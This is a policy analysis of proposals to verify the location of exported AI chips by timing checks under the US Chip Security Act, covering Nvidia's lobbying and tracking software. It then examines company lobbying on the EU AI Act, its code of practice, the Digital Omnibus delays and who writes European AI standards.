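The country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips went to Poland or Malaysia, but they wouldn't have shown whether the chips stayed there. Officials rely on exporters' paperwork and occasional visits to find that out, and location verification would give them some of the information they lack. Chipmakers and the companies that hope to sell location verification disagree about whether it would work, and some of their claims rest on physics that anyone can check.

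### How a timing check works

The method at the centre of the dispute measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Cryptographers call it distance bounding, and Stefan Brands and David Chaum described it in 1993 as a way to prove that the other party to an electronic exchange is close by. For an AI chip, it has four steps:

1. A trusted server, in a place the checker knows, sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
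2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against a matching public key that the chipmaker has certified. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied. Because the challenge was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

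A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 for the outward trip, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. The general formula is:

greatest distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time − time the chip spends answering) ÷ 2

Both times are in milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air, faster than through glass. A checker who wanted a distance limit that no signal could exceed would use that figure, and 10 milliseconds would then put the limit at 1,500 km.

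The checker may not know how long the chip takes to answer. The safe choice is then to treat that time as zero, which can only make the calculated distance too large. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its answer adds 100 km, so a chip that took 50 milliseconds would add 5,000 km and make the check useless in most places. Designers can avoid this by timing only a quick exchange and letting the chip sign the record afterwards.

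Measurements from several servers can narrow the area where a chip could be. Suppose they show that the chip is within 1,000 km of one server and within 800 km of another, and the servers are 1,500 km apart. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 300 km wide and just under 1,000 km long.

The precision officials need depends on geography. Singapore is about 1,950 km from Hainan, in southern China. A chip on Hainan would take at least 19.5 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore over fibre, while a chip in the same city as the server should take only a few. Checking is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, and if the chip took one millisecond to sign its reply, that would use up most of the time.

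### What a timing check leaves out

Internet cables rarely run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay. Both make a chip look farther away than it is, so a chip that passes the location check is almost certainly nearby, but one in the right place may still fail.

False alarms matter once a failed check has consequences. Suppose exporters checked 500,000 chips every week and 0.2% of those in their proper locations failed. Officials would receive about 1,000 false alarms a week. If the failures were random, repeated checks would remove most of them, since a chip that fails one week in 500 would fail four weeks in a row only once in 62.5 billion tries. But many failures would last, because chips break or sit in storage, and some owners keep their machines off the internet for security. Someone would have to visit those sites, so location signals would reduce inspections but not replace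 them.

The check also depends on the private key staying secret. Academic researchers have extracted comparable keys from Intel and AMD processors when they had physical possession of the machine, as a smuggler would. Each chip has its own key, which limits what a smuggler gains from extracting one, but a determined, well-funded buyer is harder to stop than a small trader.

Finally, a chip in an approved country would pass a location check even if developers in China were using it remotely. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet.

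### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism for verifying their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could rely only on techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

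The bill's definition of a mechanism now includes physical ones, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman reads the bill as requiring only one of about four options, with Commerce choosing which. Newsroom America groups the options into three kinds.

| Option | What officials would learn | Main weakness | Who could sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Which chips are at the site that day | Nothing about the time between visits | Auditors |
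| Attestation | What the company holding the chips says | Depends on that company's honesty | Hardly anyone |
| Signal | How far away a chip could be when it replies | Needs a connection and a secret key | Location-checking companies, chipmakers |

These changes matter more than the longer deadline. The original bill would have required a location check for every exported chip, but under the committee's version Commerce could accept audits alone, so a company like GeoComply might get no new business from the law. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post "not deeply researched", but it quotes enough text to show the change.

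Rehman's complaint about the audits is a good one. Periodic audits can still be announced in advance, and inspectors find less when people can prepare. Nuclear inspectors give short notice for that reason.

An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also require a final rule within a year, after "robust consultation with the public". The consultation would create a public record, which the January 2026 rule on the H200 lacks. The amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm what it should, which would make false alarms expensive. Regulators would also have to explain how the rules apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad.

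The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it as headed for the Senate's version, along with the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act. Scott supported the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Congress could publish the final text within days.

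The measures may still be dropped. Lawmakers tried to use the previous year's defence bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left the proposal out of the final package, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

The AI Overwatch Act would make location checks more useful by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. A Blackwell chip found there would then be strong evidence of smuggling. An H200 chip in China might be legal because Washington licenses some of those sales, so officials would need to match the chip to its licence.

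### Can chipmakers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

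This is one lawmaker's account, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Foster is also a physicist who designed chips before entering politics, so a simple misunderstanding of the engineering is unlikely. The word "this" could mean several things, though. Nvidia can certainly add software that reports a chip's location, but a reply of "of course" in a meeting doesn't show that the software would work against an owner who wants to hide the chip.

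The two statements also come from different speakers. The association represents companies that may lack Nvidia's engineers, so a mandate that is easy for Nvidia could be infeasible for a small chipmaker. The association also qualified its claim with "potentially". Even if Foster's account is exact, it would show that the association's largest member knew the mandate was more practical than the association told Congress and didn't correct the claim, not that the association lied.

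Nvidia's products are better evidence than either statement. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) says that the software could show which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was reporting that more than 100,000 data-centre chips were running the software, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026).

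These customers are willing, and 100,000 chips is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The software shows that collecting location data at scale is practical, but not that it works when owners are unwilling.

The H100 can already sign data, which is the part of a timing check that would be hardest to add later. Nvidia builds a unique private key into each chip at manufacture, and the chip can sign reports about its own state so that customers can check whether anyone has tampered with it. Engineers would still need to make the timed reply quick and consistent, and to test it from known places over ordinary networks, including places near the Chinese border.

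"New" is an exaggeration, since the principle is more than thirty years old and the chips already contain the keys. "Untested" is fairer if it means that the method hasn't been tested against smugglers. Whether "potentially infeasible" is accurate depends on which option Commerce picks. A signal precise enough to distinguish Hanoi from southern China might well be infeasible, but an audit plainly isn't, and the bill limits Commerce to feasible techniques anyway. That limit protects chipmakers from an impossible demand, but it also makes the whole requirement depend on what Commerce judges feasible, and Commerce would have to get most of the information for that judgment from chipmakers.

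### What Nvidia stands to lose

Nvidia earns the same money on a chip whether the buyer keeps it or a smuggler later takes it to China. Effective tracking could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales even if the company has done nothing illegal. But the bill's sponsors may be right that better checks would open new markets. Nvidia could reasonably expect either effect to be larger.

Nvidia's public account of smuggling has changed. In May 2025, the month lawmakers introduced the bill, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

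One innocent explanation for the change is that US prosecutors brought the $2.5 billion server case between the two statements. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren instead accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China. Whatever the reason for the change, the earlier denial weakened the case for the bill while Congress was considering it.

On 30 November, just before the hearing, Nvidia announced tighter oversight of how customers buy, install and access its technology. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, lists three new senior posts, for compliance, security and global intelligence. AiSeek's summary also mentions on-site checks after delivery and a requirement that new cloud companies outside the United States use security tools.

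Nvidia had several reasons to act at that moment. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) describes investigations into its sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and into Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials suspected of being a spy. Voluntary checks also fit the pattern that Yew and Judge described, in which companies use their own safeguards to argue against binding ones. Nvidia is now adopting two of the three kinds of check in the bill that its association opposes, including on-site checks, which makes it hard to keep calling those impractical.

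### Who talks to the Commerce Department

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on 1 December 2026 that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board. The campaign urged lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That aim is broader than the Chip Security Act, and the total does not show how much was spent on opposing location tracking.

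The CBS report shows a weakness in rankings of company spending, such as the one that put Anthropic ahead of Nvidia. A trade association files reports under its own name, so a ranking doesn't show how far one member steers its campaign. The CBS report also makes the association's phrase "potentially infeasible" look less like the independent view of a whole industry, although CBS does not report that Teter had anything to do with the phrase.

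Teter's contact with officials may matter more than the money. CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mascaro and Jalonick report that Democrats are investigating Lutnick's close ties to Nvidia, and that Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed frustrated Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Commerce licenses Nvidia's exports, so the two have to talk, and frequent contact between them doesn't prove regulatory capture. But the March 2026 version of the bill moved the choice of mechanism from the statute to Commerce. Opponents who failed to stop the bill could therefore still try to persuade the department they deal with most that an annual audit is enough.

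### What the sellers stand to gain

GeoComply and the six shipment-tracking companies that wrote to Congress in June 2026 have the opposite interest. GeoComply built its business on American online gambling, where state laws require betting companies to confirm that a customer is inside the state. It has good reason to hope that lawmakers will create similar demand for location checks on chips.

GeoComply also has relevant experience, since it checks locations for paying clients every day, near state borders, against people with money at stake. But gambling checks use information from phones and computers, such as satellite positioning and nearby wireless networks, and an AI chip in a data centre provides much less of it. Success with gamblers is therefore weak evidence that a timing check would catch a chip smuggler. The shipment trackers can follow a crate to its destination, which would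 help against diversion on the way, but a chip can leave a data centre long after the crate arrives.

Whether location checks would help chipmakers sell more, as the sellers claim, depends on how governments react. Chipmakers would gain if Washington made licences easier to get for chips with verified locations. The March text that Rehman quotes contains no such promise, and a chipmaker could pay for the checks and still face the same export limits.

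The sellers have much less power over their proposal than SawStop had over table saws. The bill doesn't require any company's product, and Commerce could choose not to use signals. If it did use them, Nvidia might be the most powerful supplier. A signed reply can be trusted only if the certificate linking the key to a chip can be trusted, and the chipmaker issues that certificate. GeoComply would therefore need Nvidia's cooperation to check Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia could check itself. Requiring chipmakers to let outside companies verify signatures on fair terms would give buyers a choice of checker and keep exporters from being the only ones who verify where their own chips are.

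AI developers also have an interest. OpenAI, for example, would gain if tracking left its Chinese competitors with less computing power. These interests don't make the physics wrong, but officials should expect sellers to talk about chips that pass the check in Singapore rather than chips that fail it near the border.

### Trust, security and cost

The most serious commercial objection is that foreign customers will not buy chips they believe an American agency can watch. Some evidence supports this. In July 2025, two months after lawmakers introduced the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator had its own reasons to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, so its reaction shows how a rival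 government can use a tracking law, but not necessarily how customers in Malaysia or Poland would respond.

Supporters can answer that a timing check reveals very little. It shows that a chip exists, is switched on and lies within some distance of the server, but not the customer's data or the model running on the chip. Fleet Intelligence shows that at least some customers accept more monitoring than that in return for a useful service, although they were free to refuse it and a legal requirement would remove that choice.

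The security objection is that attackers could exploit any access point built into a chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, and distinguished these from optional software that the user controls. That distinction is sound and is a reason to choose a narrow design. A chip can answer a location challenge without giving anyone remote control. A rule that made chips shut down after a failed check would require something close to remote control, and a law-abiding hospital with a broken internet connection could lose the use of its computers. Officials can reject a shutdown requirement and keep the location check.

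Software that answers outside messages can contain mistakes, and the same mistake in every exported chip would be serious. Independent security researchers would need access to the code before anyone could judge how large that risk is. If a chipmaker cited the risk but refused them access, officials would have to rely on the company's own claim.

The cost of location tracking depends on the mechanism. Most of the cost of a signal system would be fixed, so it would burden chipmakers with few sales the most, unless they could buy the service from someone else.

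Inspections shift the burden to small buyers. If a visit costs $20,000, that is $2 a chip for a data centre with 10,000 chips and $1,250 a chip for a university with 16. If customers paid, the expense would barely affect Nvidia or its largest customers.

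## Company lobbying on the EU AI Act

Lobbying on the EU AI Act is better documented than the chip-tracking dispute, in which the public has only Congressman Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private. Journalists and campaign groups obtained papers that companies wrote for officials, so anyone can compare the wording a company asked for with the wording lawmakers adopted.

### What the records show and omit

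EU law lets the public request documents that the European Commission holds, including companies' papers and officials' notes of meetings. These show what a company asked for and when, but rarely why officials accepted or rejected a request, and they leave out anything that nobody wrote down. Leaked documents have the same gaps, and the leaker also chooses what to release. The leaked papers on the 2025 code of practice came from Google, Microsoft and Meta, so they don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic wanted from it.

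Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78% of the meetings on AI that high-level Commission officials held in 2023 were with corporate interests. Meeting registers show who met officials and on what subject, but not what anyone said.

Changes in reporting rules can also distort comparisons over time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. But in late 2023 the Parliament began requiring all members to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so some of the increase probably reflects better reporting.

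According to the same analysis, digital companies declare €151 million a year in EU lobbying spending, up by a third from €113 million in 2023. Like the American totals, that figure covers lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

In France's lobbying register, companies report spending only in ranges, and lobbying done in January 2026 will not appear until March 2027, according to CMS's *Interest representation and lobbying in France*. Germany's register is more useful because it publishes some of the position papers.

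### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The AI Act mainly regulates AI according to its use, and lawmakers wrote the duties on high-risk systems with uses such as screening job applicants in mind. In 2022, they were still deciding what to do about general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, which customers could adapt to almost any use.

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The public learned of the paper nine months later from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on freedom-of-information requests.

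In the paper, OpenAI proposed four changes:

| Subject | Draft text in 2022 | OpenAI's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Exempt if the maker rules out high-risk uses, unless it has reason to expect misuse | Exempt if the maker rules out those uses, assesses misuse periodically and takes reasonable steps against it | Lawmakers created a separate category with its own duties |
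| Text or video that people could take for genuine | High-risk | Rely on the duty to disclose AI-generated content | Parliament dropped the high-risk clause by June 2023 |
| Hiring and education | Covers "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students" | Cover only systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them | Lawmakers added an exemption for systems that merely assist a decision |
| Safety updates | May need a new assessment | Exempt, but reverse the update if it causes harm | The Act has no general exemption for safety updates |

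OpenAI had a good argument about misuse, because under the draft a company could lose its exemption by looking for ways to misuse its system, which gave companies a reason not to look. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told TIME that OpenAI was asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. His criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI offered to make two of its own practices legal conditions. But a company that met those conditions would have been exempt from all the high-risk duties, and the paper did not propose that anyone check whether the company's assessments were adequate.

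Perrigo describes the lobbying as apparently successful, and OpenAI did get much of what it wanted. The evidence that its paper caused the changes is weaker. The clause on realistic text came from the European Parliament's *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022), and the Parliament itself dropped it, whereas OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties belonged with companies that put AI to high-risk uses, and they gained as much as OpenAI did. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that the popularity of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, surprised EU legislators. This gave them their own reason to rewrite the rules.

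TIME contrasted the paper with the public calls for regulation by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in May 2023 asked the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems. A company could consistently want licences for future systems and light rules for GPT-3, but licensing was a proposal for later, while the EU rules were about to apply to products OpenAI already sold. The paper's only request for more regulation was a quicker way to add new uses to the high-risk list, and OpenAI also welcomed a quicker way to remove them. Also in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then took the remark back.

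### The dispute over foundation models

By late 2023, the Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text. They disagreed most about foundation models, which are large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that other companies build products on. The Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the member states' side, wanted a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models. Under that tier, developers would have had to let testers attack a model before release and let outsiders audit it afterwards.

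Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) revealed in November that Germany, France and Italy had agreed to oppose this. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would publish a model card, a document giving a model's size, intended uses, limits and test results. Developers could be penalised only after an observation period in which they repeatedly broke their codes of conduct and did not correct the breaches.

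Two start-ups that built such models had easy access to these governments. Aleph Alpha, a German company, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, which the German group LobbyControl obtained, called for regulating the uses of models but not the models themselves. The governments' joint paper took the same position.

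The French start-up Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding in April 2023. It also had help from Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. O later told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that he had co-founded Mistral, according to the Assemblée nationale. As a minister, he had called for "more regulation" of AI. A year later, he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against the Parliament's version of the Act. His new financial interest is an obvious explanation for the change, but the rules for foundation models did not exist when he made the earlier statement.

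This is stronger evidence than a count of meetings, because the company had access to the government and the government's position matched what the company had asked for. It still doesn't show that the governments would otherwise have taken a different position, since German officials had their own reasons for wanting a domestic alternative to American AI.

Observers disagree about who won. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the three governments' campaign largely successful because the final deal removed most of the duties the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker told a press briefing by the Science Media Center (2024) that their opposition had very probably failed, since minimum rules for foundation models survived. Each is measuring from a different starting point:

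| | Parliament | Germany, France and Italy | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Binding duties, including risk assessment | Model cards and codes of conduct | Binding duties on documentation and copyright |
| Most capable models | Attack tests and outside audits | No stricter tier | Extra duties above a compute threshold |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The final Act is a compromise, and the two start-ups were content with it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable for us". The Act's heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By Corporate Europe Observatory's account, only GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in early 2024, so the Act put these duties on the start-ups' largest rival, OpenAI.

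Mistral's government opposed such a tier, although a company that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have supported it. Mistral may have expected its own models to cross the threshold before long. Another possible explanation is its partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, which included a €15 million investment. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) found that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Some Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap justified the question, but Mistral had enough reason of its own to lobby.

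### Drafting the code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* explains that developers who don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Developers therefore have much to gain from a lenient code.

The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024, and approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, model developers also got their own workshops with these experts. About half the companies on the reported list of invitees were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and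 could speak only if they had a slot. They did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission had a practical reason to talk to developers separately, since they know how their models work and the code would achieve little if none of them signed. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. Those participants were more numerous, but they did not have greater access.

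The campaign groups also found that the consultants supporting the drafting had ties to the developers. Wavestone, the lead contractor, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. It would not tell the campaigners which tasks the consultants did for the Commission, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer their questions about conflicting interests. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. But Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and a demanding code would bring it more of that work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

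The clearest evidence of influence is a change between the second and third drafts. The second draft required developers to look for and reduce the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional. The third draft made it optional, requiring developers to consider the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities.

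The shared wording shows that the two rivals coordinated or copied the same source, but the drafters may still have been right to agree with them. Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the Act, and the Act does define systemic risk as risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". But that definition also covers serious harm to fundamental rights, which would include large-scale discrimination. The companies' legal argument was therefore a better case for narrowing the duty than for making it optional.

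The copyright rules changed in a similar way. Developers had objected to checking whether datasets from other companies infringed copyright, and the third draft only required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. The final code kept some firm commitments, including one to identify and respect website owners' refusals when collecting data, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

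The US government also applied pressure. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in April in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The Commission missed its 2 May deadline amid what Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* describes as intense lobbying by the large technology companies. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few American companies privileged access to the final stage.

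The final code came out in July 2025. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Aleph Alpha signed, that OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had said they would, and that Meta refused. Google and Microsoft also signed. Meta had demanded significant changes before it would sign, and the changes in the third draft were not enough. Its refusal suggests that the final code still required something of developers, but its competitors' signatures are weak evidence that the code was strong, because signing was also the simplest way to show compliance.

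### The Digital Omnibus

Companies next sought to delay the Act. In July 2025, while the Commission was preparing an omnibus law to amend several of the EU's digital rules at once, more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year "clock stop" on the AI Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The Commission answered that it would not delay enforcement "at this time", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027, Euronews (2025) reported.

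Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposal with what companies and their trade associations had asked for. The table also shows what lawmakers adopted in 2026.

| Subject | What companies asked for | What the Commission proposed | What lawmakers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | Trade associations: 12 months after standards or guidance are ready. Meta: pause the Act | Delay to December 2027 | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
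| Public registration of systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope: abolish all registration. Dot Europe: exempt these systems | Delete the duty | Changed the duty |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Google and ITI: allow it for all AI systems | Allow it more widely | Wider permission for certain bias checks |

The registration duty matters because of the exemption that pleased OpenAI in 2023. A company can take its hiring tool out of the high-risk class by deciding that the tool only assists a decision, and outsiders can see this in the register. Deleting the duty would have left hardly any public check on that decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the adopted version as a changed registration requirement, so the industry did not get the deletion it wanted.

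The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) records, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates:

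- **2 December 2026:** the shortened deadline for existing systems to mark AI-generated content. A ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent also starts in December 2026.
- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for national authorities to set up sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.
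- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk systems built into products.

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes it examined closely matched industry positions, and criticises the Commission for skipping public consultation and an impact assessment. The number overstates the influence of the large technology companies. The Good Lobby started with changes the Commission had proposed and looked for matching requests, which left out failed requests such as Meta's call to pause the whole Act. It also attributes the eighth change, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers.

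The adopted law also contains measures the industry had not asked for in these papers. Besides the ban on sexual images, it cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to three and widened the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law also benefited some companies outside the technology industry. Machinery makers, for example, will get AI requirements through their own industry's safety law instead of directly through the AI Act.

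### How the companies' case holds up

Companies made three main arguments for looser or later rules. One was legal certainty, and OpenAI's 2022 paper gave a fair example. A tool that helps a recruiter write a job description might have counted as "advertising vacancies" and so as high-risk, although it has no say in who gets the job. Better wording can fix that. A delay does much less for certainty, and it penalises companies that had already paid to be ready for August 2026, because their competitors can now put off the same expense. It also encourages companies to ask for more changes. Technology lobbyists were doing so by December 2025, before lawmakers had agreed to the delay.

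The second argument was the cost to small companies. The 2023 open letter *Artificial Intelligence* warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for anyone developing foundation models. Mistral AI has since argued similarly for simpler regulation, citing its experience as a start-up. A cost that barely affects Google could be serious for a company with 22 employees. The compute threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting smaller models from the heaviest duties.

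But most small companies use models that someone else built. Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (2022) proposed sharing duties between model makers and the companies that adapt their models, so that neither was overburdened. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from the organisation ALLAI that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act could itself stifle innovation. Similarly, Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model shows that a rule for the adapting company alone can leave it with most of the cost. The start-ups that lobbied against duties for model makers were therefore not speaking for small companies in general.

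The favourable text of 2023 did not save Europe's other model makers. By January 2025, well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). The rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so compliance costs are very unlikely to have been the main cause, although the prospect of regulation may have put off some investors.

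The companies' strongest argument for postponement was that standards were missing. They were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow before the high-risk rules began, and the standards were late. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, published by the national standards body Danish Standards, gives the same reason for the postponement. But the argument did not justify the companies' request to pause the rules for general-purpose models, because developers of those models had the code of practice to follow. In early July 2025 Mistral joined the call for a pause, and by the end of the month it had said it would sign the code.

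The trade association DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards were ready, so each month the standards committee fell behind would have postponed those rules by a month. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* found that 55% of the committee members it could identify worked for corporations or consultancies, so many of the people writing the standards would have had employers or clients who gained from delay. The fixed dates that lawmakers chose remove that incentive, unless companies expect lawmakers to postpone the rules again.

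## Who writes the European AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee that fell behind, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. The European Commission has asked it for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the law before it goes on sale).

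Earlier European standards dealt with questions such as how easily a toy may catch fire. The AI Act is the first law to rely on harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights, as Corporate Europe Observatory points out, and engineering alone can't settle what protecting them requires. For example, the Act requires the risks that remain in a high-risk system after its maker has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

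### How the committee works

A standard normally goes through four stages:

1. Experts in one of JTC 21's working groups write a draft. They speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country.
2. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, open the draft to public comment. This stage is called the enquiry.
3. The national bodies vote on the final text.
4. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, gives it legal effect through the Official Journal.

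Each national body runs a "mirror committee" on AI to decide how the country will vote, and the country's delegates must keep to that position. A company joins by paying the national body a membership fee. A small German company will probably join only DIN, whereas Google can join in every country where it has an office. Google can therefore help decide several countries' votes, though it has no vote of its own.

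Some participants can't vote. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. It said they explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them. EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can argue in the working groups but can't vote.

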